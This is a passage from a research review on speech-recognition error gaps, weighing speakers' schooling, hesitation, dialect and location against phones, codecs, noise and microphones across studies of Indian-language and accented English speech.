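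A learner's stage of education may make little difference by itself. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of ASR on the Automatic Analysis of Linguistic Complexity*, report a WER of 18.2% for L2 English learners at school and 17.3% for those at university. The WER for individual speakers ranged from about 10% to 30%.

Recognition errors are more clearly linked to hesitation. *LearnerVoice* (Kim, Myung and colleagues, 2024) contains 50 hours of English from 58 Korean adults taking one-to-one lessons by video call. Fillers such as "um" averaged 13.6 per hundred words, against 7.7 in Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. Repetitions and restarts were only slightly more common, at 12.7 against 11.8.

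Annotators then labelled the causes of 4,139 errors that a small English-only version of Whisper made in 16 of the lessons. They linked 37.6% to fillers, 17.1% to repetitions and restarts, and 4.8% to ungrammatical expressions. Kim and colleagues report a combined total of 54.2%, although the three figures add up to 59.5%, perhaps because some errors had more than one label.

These shares are high partly because the reference transcripts keep every hesitation. When Whisper shortened "it can it can increase" to "it can increase", the scoring counted two deletions. Removing fillers from both texts before scoring would have eliminated over a third of the errors.

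A training experiment in the same study helps to separate the effects of hesitation and accent. Further training on about 185,000 words of Switchboard reduced the small Whisper model's WER on the Korean learners from 18.4% to 15.0%. The model can't have learned a Korean accent from Switchboard's American callers, so the most likely reason for the improvement is that it learned to transcribe fillers and repeated words. Training on the same amount of LearnerVoice instead reduced the WER to 10.3%, and errors that annotators had attributed to pronunciation fell by more than any other kind. Both hesitation and accent seem to have contributed to the original error rate.

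But hesitation in English is weak evidence about schooling. Korean adults who pay for private tutoring are unlikely to have left school early, and they hesitate because they are speaking a second language. Long experience of speaking English in public doesn't remove the habit either. Rai and colleagues found that Whisper made the most errors on the longest-serving Indian professors, with a median WER of 13.3%, against 11.2% for those who started teaching most recently. These longer-serving lecturers often filled pauses with "uh" or "ok", or by repeating their last words.

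Speakers' grammar can also affect how accurately their speech is transcribed, apart from their accent. Whisper changed one Korean learner's "I seems to be affected" to "I seem to be affected". *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024), a study of Swiss schoolchildren, attributes such changes to the recogniser's language model. Teachers need to see the mistakes, so a corrected transcript can be less useful to them. For that reason, *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) kept non-standard forms in its reference transcripts of online Spanish classes.

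Grammar caused few of the errors in LearnerVoice, but Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, found a larger effect among L1 speakers. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and shorten the end of "test" to "tes". The researchers ran 10,036 utterances through five recognisers. A missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than a shortened ending did, and the shortened ending mainly affected its own word. When both occurred, their effects added up. Both are regular features of the dialect, not signs of poor schooling, but the result shows that grammar can cause errors separately from pronunciation. An L2 speaker who leaves out the verb might have the same problem.

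People who learned English outside a classroom may also mix languages. A recogniser designed for one language at a time can then misidentify the language, or replace a local word with a similar-sounding English one. Cameroon Pidgin English, which draws most of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar, is an extreme case. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) reports that Whisper's best WER on it was 66.6% with the language set to English. Some of those errors were only spelling differences, because Pidgin has no standard spelling. Whisper's automatic language detection rarely identified the speech as English. Pidgin is a language in its own right that many Cameroonians with degrees speak, so the result reflects the language rather than its speakers' education.

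People who seldom read may say a displayed sentence one word at a time, with long pauses that separate each word from the context that would help a recogniser identify it. They may also misread more words, and these misreadings count as recognition errors when the transcript is scored against the prompt.

### Two large tests of Indian languages

Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, recorded 5,099 people in 356 districts, covering 22 Indian languages but not English. They recruited native speakers of varied ages, occupations and education levels. The speakers read sentences aloud, answered prompts and held conversations over a telephone line. The field recordings total 43 hours, and the team added 56 hours of difficult audio from internet videos.

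Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) recorded 36,691 people talking in pairs about everyday topics in 15 Indian languages for *Voice of India*. The speakers joined through an online platform, often with cheap phones and unstable connections. The researchers divided India into 139 regional clusters and sampled each in proportion to its population. They report results by income, age and gender, but not by schooling.

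Both tests accept several spellings of the same word, because many Indian languages have no single spelling for words borrowed from English. This avoids counting a correctly recognised word as an error just because the transcriber spelled it differently.

In both Vimarsha and Voice of India, slow speech came with more errors, though the size of the difference varied greatly. At fewer than two characters a second, even the most accurate system in Vimarsha had an error rate of 67.4%. Bhogale and colleagues suspect that hesitation and long pauses are the cause, but the internet videos also include chanting and choirs, so some of the slowest clips may not be hesitant speech. In Voice of India, a more ordinary comparison, the open-source recogniser IndicConformer had a WER of 27.6% on the slowest quarter of recordings and 24.8% at moderate speeds, and very fast speech was as difficult as slow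 speech.

### A schooling gap in one model

Vimarsha allows a direct comparison by schooling. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, had an error rate more than five points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates. Bhogale and colleagues found this gap largely absent in the other models. IndicConformer, from the AI4Bharat group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had the lowest error rates throughout, and they varied by less than two points across age, gender and area (apparently urban or rural residence).

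All the systems transcribed the same recordings, so if worse phones, noisier homes or careless reference transcripts fully explained the higher error rate for people without schooling, every system should have shown it. Only one did, which suggests that the cause lies partly in what that model learned. AI4Bharat also produced IndicVoices, an earlier collection whose recruitment methods Vimarsha follows. IndicConformer's developers therefore had access to speech from a similar range of people, while Google doesn't publish a breakdown of the voices Gemini learned from.

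If that accounts for the difference, schooling affects how people speak, but having little of it needn't raise the error rate once the training data includes enough such speakers. This explanation is then similar to the one about missing accents, except that the training data would need to cover a community's vocabulary, pace and sentence structure as well as its pronunciation.

The mix of recordings could also produce Gemini's gap, even if Gemini recognised comparable speech equally well at every level of schooling. People who can't read can't record written sentences, so they may have contributed more conversation. Gemini's error rate was about 22% on read speech and 39% on conversation. If conversation made up 60% of the recordings from people without schooling and 30% of those from graduates, and the rest was read speech, the difference in mix would create a gap of about five points (0.3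 × 17).

An uneven mix of languages could have the same effect. On the field recordings in Manipuri, Gemini's error rate was 51.8% and IndicConformer's was 10.6%. If people without schooling were more common among speakers of languages that Gemini handles badly, Gemini would have a schooling gap and IndicConformer might not. Bhogale and colleagues averaged the results over 22 languages. The schooling gap for each language and type of speech would tell us much more, but they don't report it.

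Measuring differences between groups in percentage points also makes the models look more different than they are. Gemini made far more errors overall, so a five-point difference is between an eighth and a quarter of its error rate, depending on the type of speech. IndicConformer's error rate on the field recordings averaged roughly 10 to 15%, so a difference of nearly two points would be a similar share of its errors.

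### Districts, cities and languages

Error rates vary much more between districts than between levels of schooling. IndicConformer's error rate in Vimarsha ranged from 4.6% in Bharuch, in Gujarat, to 54.9% in Koppal, in northern Karnataka. The average district had only 14 speakers, so a few difficult recordings could greatly change its error rate. But nearby Gadag and Dharwad also had high rates, at 52.2% and 47.6%, while Hassan, in southern Karnataka, had 18.2%. Chance alone would not easily produce such a cluster. Bhogale and colleagues suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi may have shaped the Kannada spoken in the north.

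Poor schooling doesn't explain the geographic pattern of errors well. Dharwad has long been a university town. Two districts of Kerala, Kollam and Kottayam, also had error rates above 45%, and Kerala had the highest literacy rate of any Indian state in the 2011 census. Its main language, Malayalam, often uses one long word where English uses several, so a single misrecognised sound can make a larger share of the words in a sentence wrong.

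District error rates in Voice of India, averaged over four systems, ranged from about 4% in Nainital, a hill district in the north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Metropolitan districts tended to have lower error rates, which fits the idea that living in a city makes speech easier to recognize. But error rates were also generally below 10% in districts of Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and Madhya Pradesh, states where over 70% of people lived in rural areas in the 2011 census.

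Many of those rural districts have Hindi in common. Sarvam Audio, a commercial Indian system and the most accurate overall, had a WER of 5.0% on Hindi, 17.6% on Chhattisgarhi, 20.9% on Bhojpuri and 24.8% on Maithili. People speak Bhojpuri and Maithili in northern Bihar, where district error rates were high. The differences in error rates between districts therefore partly reflect differences in language. City dwellers may also speak more standard forms of a language than villagers do, so their speech, rather than city life itself, could explain the lower error rates in cities.

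To measure the effect of rural residence, researchers need to compare villagers and townspeople who speak the same language. Vimarsha comes closest, reporting a difference of less than two points between rural and urban speakers for IndicConformer, but it gives only an average across languages. For this model at least, a speaker's district mattered far more than whether it was rural.

Voice of India also reports WERs of 55 to 65% for migrants in Tamil Nadu, in the far south, who speak Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India. Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio averaged about 17% for the language as a whole. Moving to another state wouldn't normally change a person's accent enough to explain this difference. The migrants may have mixed in Tamil words, worked in noisier places or had worse connections, or some recordings may have had the wrong language label. The benchmark has only 349 Chhattisgarhi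 speakers across 67 districts, about five per district, and Bhogale and colleagues don't give the number of migrants, so the result may depend on very few people.

People with higher incomes had slightly higher error rates, the opposite of what one would expect if disadvantage caused the errors. For both Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, the variation between income groups was less than 2%. Bhogale and colleagues suggest that richer speakers mix in more English. If so, schooling may make someone easier to recognise in English and slightly harder to recognise in Hindi.

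The small income gap doesn't show that poverty makes no difference. Everyone in the test had access to a phone and an internet connection, passed a screening task and could use the recording platform. The poorest people who managed this may differ from those who could not.

### Rural women who speak Bhojpuri

Joshi, George and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Every Voice*, recorded women in villages of fewer than 3,000 people in three districts of Uttar Pradesh, a group that most speech collections leave out. Some of the women had little or no formal education. Few had smartphones, so coordinators recorded them on a small number of shared devices, often in village health centres with better connections. Using shared devices probably reduced the differences between phones that complicate other comparisons.

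The resulting test has 72 minutes of Bhojpuri speech from 51 women, on agriculture, health, finance and government schemes. A recogniser trained on Bhojpuri and Hindi had a WER of 33.3%, while the best published result for Hindi on another test was about 15%. Adding synthetic Bhojpuri and Hindi speech in the voices of other rural women to the training data lowered the WER to 29.1%.

The difference between Bhojpuri and Hindi could come from rural life, schooling or the language itself. Joshi and colleagues had no urban Bhojpuri speakers or Bhojpuri-speaking men for comparison, and they don't report errors by education. Six large public collections contain only 83 transcribed hours of Bhojpuri, compared with 5,265 of Hindi.

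Voice of India allows a rough comparison, since its Bhojpuri speakers include men and come from 99 districts. IndicConformer, which does not officially support Bhojpuri, had a WER of 35.4% on them, close to the result for the village women. The systems, recordings and scoring all differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But if rural women were much harder to recognise than other Bhojpuri speakers, the two error rates would probably differ more.

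Vocabulary also mattered. Synthetic speech about the four subjects in the test helped more than the same amount of synthetic speech on general subjects.

### Social class in English and Finnish

Social class can affect English pronunciation as well as grammar and vocabulary. In the 1960s the linguist William Labov asked staff in New York department stores where to find goods that he knew were on the "fourth floor". Staff in the more expensive stores were more likely to pronounce the "r" in both words. Accent may therefore explain a difference in recognition errors between social classes, even among people from the same city.

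Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024), in *Classist Tools*, looked for class differences using 95,000 utterances from 19 television shows and films. They gave each production a class label based on its main characters, such as lower-class for *The Sopranos* and upper-class for *Arrested Development*. They tested three recognisers, including Whisper medium. In the shows they labelled American, WER was lower for higher social classes and for white characters.

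This is weak evidence about real speakers because the characters are fictional, and actors may exaggerate or flatten a way of speaking. Cercas Curry and colleagues used subtitles as the reference, which often shorten what people say. They could not reliably separate the characters' lines, so they calculated one error rate for each episode or film. With so few shows in each class, a crime drama with street noise can raise the error rate for "lower-class" speech regardless of accent or grammar. They also counted *Trailer Park Boys*, a Canadian series, as American.

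*Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (2022) compares real speakers, though they are politicians speaking Finnish and do not include the extremes of schooling. Education level appeared to affect the error rate only for men, which suggests that more schooling does not always make speech easier to recognise.

### Schooling and residence in Indian English

Few studies directly test whether schooling or location affects recognition of L2 English. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 400 studies, but the demographic search terms it lists include accent, gender, age and race, not education, income or rural residence. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) uses an American collection that records socioeconomic background, which is not the same as schooling. Two Indian studies, the only such studies found for this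 report, are more direct. One compares L2 English speakers by completed education, and the other compares them by urban or rural home.

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025), the education study, covers 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews in English, Hindi and Kannada, made on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. The researchers used Saarika 2.5, a commercial Indian system, to compare groups of speakers because it supplied the time of each word. Saarika's overall WER in English was 34.3%, compared with 14.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study has no breakdown of Gemini's errors by group.

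Across the three languages, the median WER was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors. In English the gap was smaller, at 47.2% for patients and 44.4% for doctors. Doctors have more schooling than most patients, so the gap is consistent with an effect of schooling. But the phone may have been closer to the doctor, and patients often gave short or broken answers. Depression can also slow a patient's speech, and mania can speed it up. The recordings include only seven doctors and 110 patients, so one unusually clear or unclear doctor could shift the result.

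Kumar and colleagues also compared patients with and without a degree:

| | English | Hindi | Kannada | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER, patients without a degree | 31.9% | 39.4% | 54.3% | 43.2% |
| WER, patients with a degree | 32.8% | 37.1% | 48.9% | 37.6% |
| Recordings, without / with a degree | 18 / 36 | 44 / 14 | 40 / 10 | 102 / 60 |

In English, patients without a degree had a slightly lower error rate. The gap for all three languages together is 5.6 points, which is larger than in any one of them, because most patients with a degree spoke English, where Saarika made the fewest errors, while most of the others spoke Hindi or Kannada. If both groups had the same mix of languages as the whole collection, the gap would shrink to about 2.2 points, so more than half of it comes from differences in language.

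The English result doesn't rule out an effect of schooling. Every English-speaking patient had at least secondary education, so the comparison leaves out the people for whom the effect should be largest. The two education groups had WERs of about 32% and 33% in English, but the figure for all English-speaking patients was 47%, which no mixture of the two groups could produce. So the education figures probably cover whole interviews, including the doctors' words, which would hide part of any difference between patients.

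The regional results for English are even less reliable. The WER was 32.6% for patients from the south, based on 42 recordings. The figures for the east (30.8%), north (38.0%) and north-east (38.2%) are based on only three to five recordings each. The west had the highest WER, 60.8%, but that figure comes from a single recording, so we can't draw conclusions about the region from it. Kumar and colleagues attribute the high WER to patients from the west using abbreviations.

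In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) recorded conversational English from 112 urban and rural high-school and college students in India, all of whom spoke English as a second language. They scored speech recognition systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon against reference transcripts written by freelance transcribers. At first, the systems seemed to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones.

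The researchers then corrected the transcripts against the recordings, and the gap disappeared. The transcribers, who lived in cities, had fixed the rural students' missing words, misplaced articles and wrong prepositions, despite instructions not to. The software had mostly transcribed what the students said, and the scoring had counted its correct words as errors. Correcting the transcripts improved the results only for the rural students.

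This is the reverse of Whisper correcting the Korean learner's "I seems". The systems Mishra and Gorana tested are five years old, and newer ones with stronger language models may change more of what people say. Their speakers were all students, so the study provides little evidence about adults who left school early. But the rural students' grammar was enough to create an apparent gap in recognition, even though the transcribers made most of the mistakes.

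## The case that phones, networks and noise cause the gap

A recogniser never receives an exact copy of the speaker's voice, because the phone and the network alter it. If the recording channel is the main cause of the gap, one person's error rate should change a lot from phone to phone, and people with different accents should have similar error rates on the same phone in the same room.

Bad audio raises error rates for everyone, so it can cause a gap between groups only if accented speakers have worse audio on average, or if the same bad audio raises their error rates more. Researchers have often measured the overall effect of bad audio but have rarely tested either condition.

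### From the mouth to the model

Distance and echoes can degrade speech before it reaches the phone. Each time the distance between mouth and microphone doubles, the direct speech gets about 6 decibels weaker, while the background noise stays the same. Moving a phone from 10 to 40 centimetres from the mouth therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 12 decibels. Echoes from the walls also become louder relative to the direct speech, and the echo of a loud vowel can cover the weaker consonant after it. *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (2018) describes an early test in which researchers played recorded English through a loudspeaker in real rooms. Even without added noise, a recogniser's WER on the distant microphones was 19.0%, more than double its WER on the original audio.

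Noise covers the quietest sounds first. In English these include "f" and "th", which a noisy street can hide while the vowels stay clear. Traffic rumble is strongest at low frequencies, where it can also cover the hum of "m" and "n". Other people's voices occupy the same frequencies as the speaker's, and the recogniser may transcribe their words by mistake.

The phone then processes the sound. Automatic gain control turns the volume up for quiet speech and down for loud speech. It may react too slowly to amplify a faint consonant after a loud vowel, and it can amplify background noise during a pause. Speech that is too loud for the microphone loses the peaks of its sound wave, which adds false frequencies. Noise suppression removes steady hiss, but an aggressive setting can also weaken "s" and "f", which are hisses too. *Mic2Mic* (Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues, 2020) points out that manufacturers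 choose such settings, so two devices can produce different audio even if their microphones respond alike.

A narrowband call cuts off the upper frequencies. Vowels mostly survive because the frequencies that distinguish them are lower. "S" loses most of its energy, and "f" and "th", which are weak hisses spread over a wide range, lose part of theirs. All three leave a similar faint noise. This makes "sin", "fin" and "thin" hard to tell apart, which is why people spelling a name over the phone say "S for sugar".

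Compression removes further detail. G.711, the usual landline codec, sends 64,000 bits a second, while the original GSM codec for 2G mobile phones sends 13,000. GSM saves data partly by predicting each stretch of sound from the one before, which works well for a steady vowel but less well for irregular sounds such as "f" or the burst of a "t".

Internet calls also split speech into packets, often of 20 milliseconds each. The burst of a "t" can be that short, so a single lost packet may turn "seat" into "sea". Losing several packets in a row can remove a syllable.

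### The same English speech in worse conditions

Researchers can measure these effects by damaging copies of a recording. The speaker, accent and words are then identical in every copy. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, did this with read and conversational English, and averaged the WERs of seven recognisers, including Whisper large-v3 and Gemini 3 Pro:

| Change to the recording | Read speech | Conversation |
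|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| GSM codec | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| G.711 codec | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Room echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Speaker 4 to 16 metres away | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Flattened peaks | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Noise inserted between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

People who listened to samples from the benchmark had an average error rate of only 4.7%, so most of the words were still audible.

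On conversational speech, the two telephone codecs degraded recognition much less than echo or clipping. On read speech, G.711 raised WER by 6.3 points and GSM by 1.1, which is odd because G.711 keeps more detail. These figures are averages over seven systems and can hide one that failed badly, so small differences between codecs mean little here.

Noise between stretches of conversation caused by far the most errors, probably because recognisers wrote words where nobody had spoken. Hesitant speakers pause more, so their recordings have more gaps where this can happen. Bad audio and lack of fluency might therefore produce more errors together than either would alone, although the test did not compare fluent and hesitant speakers.

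Ginjala and colleagues simulated dropouts by silencing scattered parts of English recordings from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people in the United States read the same set of prompts. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate of the nine recognisers they tested, had a WER of 4.7% on the original recordings. Strong echo raised the WER only to 5.0%, and noise as powerful as the speech raised it to 7.4%. When 30% of the audio was silenced, the WER reached 33.9%. Dropouts apparently do more harm than noise, even to a good recogniser, because it can't recover the missing speech.

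The channel can also matter more than the accent. For *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people asking questions about their finances for the British bank NatWest. They made all the recordings in quiet conditions and then simulated worse ones. The average WER was 6.0% on the original recordings, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% after telephone processing, 20.0% with other people talking, and 28.6% with several device and codec faults at once.

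Haq and colleagues also compared speakers with Scottish, southern English, other British and non-British accents. For ten of the eleven recogniser set-ups, the highest and lowest group average WERs were only 1.5 to 3.3 points apart. Speakers with non-British accents had the lowest WER in several set-ups, including the most accurate one. But these figures average over all the audio conditions, so they don't show how large the accent gap was on clean audio. The study also provides little evidence about people with weak English or heavy accents, since its volunteers were reading prompts for a British bank.

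Phone recordings also complicate one of the best arguments that missing accents cause the gap. Wav2Vec2, which learned to transcribe from audiobooks, had a WER of 24.9% on the Indian speakers in Svarah, and the lack of Indian voices in its training data seemed to explain this. Ginjala and colleagues tested what appears to be the same recogniser on Fair-Speech, a set of mobile recordings of American speakers, and its WER was 26.3% for white speakers and 32.2% overall, compared with 1.8% on clean audiobooks. A recogniser trained on audiobooks can therefore do as badly on American voices as on Indian ones when it is tested on other kinds of recording. The phones may not be responsible for the whole increase, because the Fair-Speech prompts also differ from audiobooks in vocabulary and style.

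### Codecs, bit depth and noise in Hindi

The most detailed test of telephone audio in an Indian language comes from Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*. They took Hindi recordings from two public collections, FLEURS and Kathbath, and degraded them in controlled ways. They then ran two recognisers on the results: the Hindi version of IndicConformer and a Hindi version of Whisper large-v3. They plot the error rates without listing them, but describe the direction of each effect:

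| Change to the recording | Effect on WER |
|---|---|
| "2G": 8 kHz sampling and the GSM codec | Consistently higher |
| "3G": 8 kHz sampling, nothing above 3,400 Hz, no codec | Close to the original |
| "4G": 16 kHz sampling, nothing above 8,000 Hz | Close to the original |
| "5G": the Opus codec | Slightly higher |
| 12 or 10 bits per measurement instead of 16 | Stable |
| 8 bits | Sharply higher |
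| 6 bits | Substantially higher |

Compression probably caused most of the harm in Basu and colleagues' network tests, although they conclude that limited bandwidth does the most. Their 2G and 3G tests both removed the upper frequencies, but only the 2G test also compressed the speech, and WER stayed close to the original in the 3G test. Real 3G calls compress speech too, so their WER may be higher than in this test. The 4G test changed almost nothing because a recording sampled at 16 kHz has no frequencies above 8,000 Hz to remove.

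Losing the high frequencies of "s" therefore seems to have reduced these Hindi recognisers' accuracy only a little. In the test by Tay and colleagues, G.711 raised WER on English conversation by only 0.6 points, even though the loss might matter more in English, where a final "s" marks plurals and possessives. Other cues probably make up for much of the missing sound.

Bit depth sets how finely a recording measures the height of the sound wave. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 levels, eight allow 256 and six allow 64. With 64 levels, the loudest vowel spans about 32 steps on each side of zero, and a consonant one thirtieth as high spans about one step, so most of its detail is lost. Basu and colleagues spaced the levels evenly, so their 8-bit result doesn't apply directly to landlines, where the G.711 standard also uses eight bits but places the levels closer together for quiet sounds.

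Basu and colleagues also reduced the sampling rate to 8 or 4 kHz and tried to restore the recordings to 16 kHz. Ordinary conversion raised WER moderately. Two neural programs, VoiceFixer and AudioSR, filled in plausible high frequencies and made the audio sound better to people, but WER rose further. The team suspects that the invented sounds cause recognition errors. Software that cleans up a call for a human listener may therefore make it harder to transcribe automatically.

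WER also rose as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, whether the team added white noise, environmental sounds or other voices. Other voices raised WER the most, although the Whisper model performed better with them than IndicConformer did. These experiments show how the channel can affect recognition of Hindi, but they do not compare groups of speakers.

### Audio quality in Voice of India and Vimarsha

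Bhogale and colleagues used DNSMOS, a program that predicts how people would rate audio quality, to divide the Voice of India recordings into quarters. The recordings are in Indian languages, not English. ElevenLabs Scribe's WER rose from 15.31% in the best quarter to 25.20% in the worst, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 13.42% to 23.44%. Both rose by about ten points, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's WER varied by less than two points between income groups.

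The worst quarter excludes the very worst audio because the team had already removed recordings with low scores. But the people with poor recordings may also have spoken different languages or dialects from those with good ones, so the phone and the network may not account for all ten points. Even if they did, they would produce a ten-point gap between two groups only if everyone in one group had audio from the worst quarter and everyone in the other had audio from the best.

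Automatic quality scores also predict transcription accuracy imperfectly. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) used several neural codecs, which learn from recordings how to shrink speech, to compress conversations in African-accented English. NISQA, another program that predicts listeners' ratings, gave its highest score to a version on which Whisper had a WER of 68.5%.

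The abstract of the Voice of India paper mentions an analysis by device type, and the introduction lists the recording device among the factors studied. But the paper gives no results by device, so readers can't tell whether people with cheaper phones had higher error rates.

Vimarsha reports a harsher test, also in Indian languages. Bhogale and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 38.7 decibels in their field recordings and 10.8 decibels in their clips from internet videos. IndicConformer and Saaras, a commercial Indian system, had average WERs of roughly 10 to 15% on the field recordings and 27 to 34% on the internet clips. The average WER rose from 12.2% to 36.8% for Amazon's system and from 35.8% to 89.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe.

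Noise doesn't explain all of this, because the team chose difficult clips. They kept those on which three recognisers disagreed, or in which a sound classifier detected noise, laughter or similar events. Clips that make recognisers disagree are bound to have high error rates, whatever causes the disagreement. The same background sound could also affect systems very differently. On clips with a ringing telephone, Saaras had a WER of at least 80% while others were below 30%, though no system did badly on clips with mechanical fans.

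Every system also did substantially worse on Vimarsha's telephone conversations, sampled at 8 kHz, than on read speech. The difference was about 17 points for Gemini 3 Pro. But people speak less carefully in conversation, which could account for most of the difference. In the English test by Tay and colleagues, WER was 16 points higher for conversation than for read speech before the team applied any telephone processing.

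Audio quality differed between groups in Vimarsha, even though all field teams followed the same procedure. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 47.0 decibels for Hindi and 28.4 for Bodo, on which every system did badly. However, at 28.4 decibels the speech has about 700 times the power of the noise, so background noise is unlikely to explain much of the difference in accuracy between the two languages.

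### One voice on several microphones

Comparing people who own different phones can't isolate the effect of the phone, because the people differ too. Asking one person to read the same passage into each phone in turn helps, but people pause and stumble differently each time. To isolate the device, researchers need to record one reading on several devices at once, or play the same recording to each device. Any consistent difference in errors then comes from the devices or where they were placed.

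Mathur and colleagues re-recorded the English speech in the LibriSpeech test set on three microphones at once, in a chamber that absorbs echoes. The microphones were small models for embedded devices, not phones. Mozilla's DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 6.5% on the original files, 23.5% on a ReSpeaker microphone, 26.1% on a plug-in USB microphone and 41.1% on a Matrix Voice. The Matrix Voice recordings had little power at high frequencies, perhaps because its software filtered them out.

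Playing the speech aloud may have caused part of the rise from 6.5%, but it can't explain the difference of nearly 18 points between the best and worst microphones, since they all recorded the same sound. The recogniser is a more serious limitation, because DeepSpeech2 is many years old and current systems were trained on far more varied recordings.

A more recent test, *MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), recorded six conversations in which one person spoke fluent second-language English and the other spoke German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. A video-conferencing unit and a small microphone array stood between them, and one speaker wore smart glasses with microphones. In the only conversation where the English speaker wore the glasses, Whisper's WER for the same words from that speaker was 15.1% on the glasses, 21.2% on the conferencing unit and 39.1% on the array.

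In the other five conversations, the WERs for English were 9.7%, 8.2% and 12.2%. The array's WER was 4 points higher than the conferencing unit's for most English speakers but 18 points higher for one. That person may have had an accent that was harder to recognise, spoken more softly or turned away from the table, and a single case can't show which. The speakers made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, so any mistakes they missed would lower its measured WER.

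Ordinary phones can also differ in how they record speech. *Multilingual Audio-Visual Smartphone Dataset And Evaluation* (2021) compared five smartphones using software that identifies people by voice. The software worked better when the two recordings it compared came from the same manufacturer's phones, so each make seems to alter the sound in its own way. But identifying a speaker is a different task from transcribing words.

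To test whether phones cause the accent gap, researchers would need to record L1 and L2 speakers on the same set of ordinary phones. No published study seems to have done this. Soria and colleagues played recordings of eleven accents to a single iPhone, and error rates still differed several-fold. Differences between phones can't explain that, but differences in the quality of the original recordings might explain some of it.

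### Whether bad audio harms accented speech more

There is good reason to expect that it does. Suppose the surrounding words make the wrong word five times as likely as the right one. In a quiet room, an L1 speaker's pronunciation makes the right word 20 times as likely as the wrong one, and an accented speaker's makes it 8 times as likely. The odds of the right word are then 20/5 = 4 for the L1 speaker and 8/5 = 1.6 for the accented speaker, so the recogniser gets both right.

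If moderate noise halves the evidence from the sound, the odds fall to 2 and 0.8, and the recogniser now gets only the accented speaker's word wrong. If the noise drowns out the word completely, the sound no longer helps to tell the two words apart, so the odds are 1/5 for both speakers and the recogniser gets the word wrong for both. The gap should therefore widen when damage to the sound is moderate and narrow when it is extreme.

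Ginjala and colleagues found some evidence of both effects in English recordings from Common Voice. They added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels and compared Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER for each accent:

| Accent | Clips | Original | With noise | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% | +3.5 |
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% | +3.5 |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% | +1.6 |
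| England | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% | +1.3 |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% | −0.7 |

The gap between Indian and US speakers nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 points. With 30% of the audio silenced, the ratio of the highest accent error rate to the lowest fell for every recogniser.

The table shows one of the clearest cases of the gap widening, which is why Ginjala and colleagues singled it out. The original recordings also came from people's own devices. If the Indian speakers already had worse microphones, the added noise may have pushed their audio past a threshold that others did not reach. In that case, the extra errors would come from the devices as well as the accents.

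Other kinds of damage affected accents unpredictably. Inserting a long silence into each recording raised Whisper large-v3's WER from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England, but lowered it from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian speakers. Ginjala and colleagues think the silence interrupted the repeated phrases that Whisper had been wrongly adding to some Indian speakers' transcripts.

The way a system processes audio can affect one accent more than others, even when the audio itself is no worse. In the banking test, Haq and colleagues gave the recogniser Qwen3-ASR-1.7B either whole recordings or one-second pieces, as a live service might. Splitting the audio roughly doubled the WER for Scottish speakers, from 11.4% to 22.2%, while the WER for every other group rose by less than three points.

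Neural codecs could favour the accents they were mainly trained on. On 49 conversations in African-accented English, Okocha and Grant report that Whisper's WER was 17.3% without compression and between 28% and 76% after neural compression. In a separate test, they trained one codec further on about 35 hours of African-accented speech, which lowered Whisper's WER from 21.2% to 17.8%. However, their main results list a WER of 29.7%, not 21.2%, for that codec before the extra training, at the same setting and apparently on the same conversations. They also tested no L1 speakers, so the codecs may raise WER equally for everyone.

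Older telephone codecs showed no such bias in *InterBias-SV* (2026), which tested voice identification. GSM, G.711 and two other codecs changed the average error rate by less than one percentage point for both L1 and L2 English speakers. This is only weak evidence about transcription, because a system can identify a voice without recognising every consonant.

If noisier recordings caused the gap for accented speakers, adjusting for noise should shrink it. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) made this adjustment when comparing ethnic groups in Fair-Speech. The differences in WER remained in all 34 model versions tested, and the ratio of the highest group WER to the lowest grew by 15% on average. Noise therefore doesn't explain the gaps between these American groups, although echo and distortion might still contribute. The result may not hold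 for India or Nigeria, where phones and connections vary more.

*Leveraging native language information for improved accented speech recognition* (2019) tested a recogniser trained on US and Australian English, keeping the recording conditions the same for every accent. The recogniser got 15.2% of characters wrong for US speakers, 18.4% for Hispanic speakers and 31.9% for Indian speakers. A worse phone or connection can't explain why the error rate was about twice as high for Indian speakers as for US speakers.

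## The case that data collection shapes the measured gap

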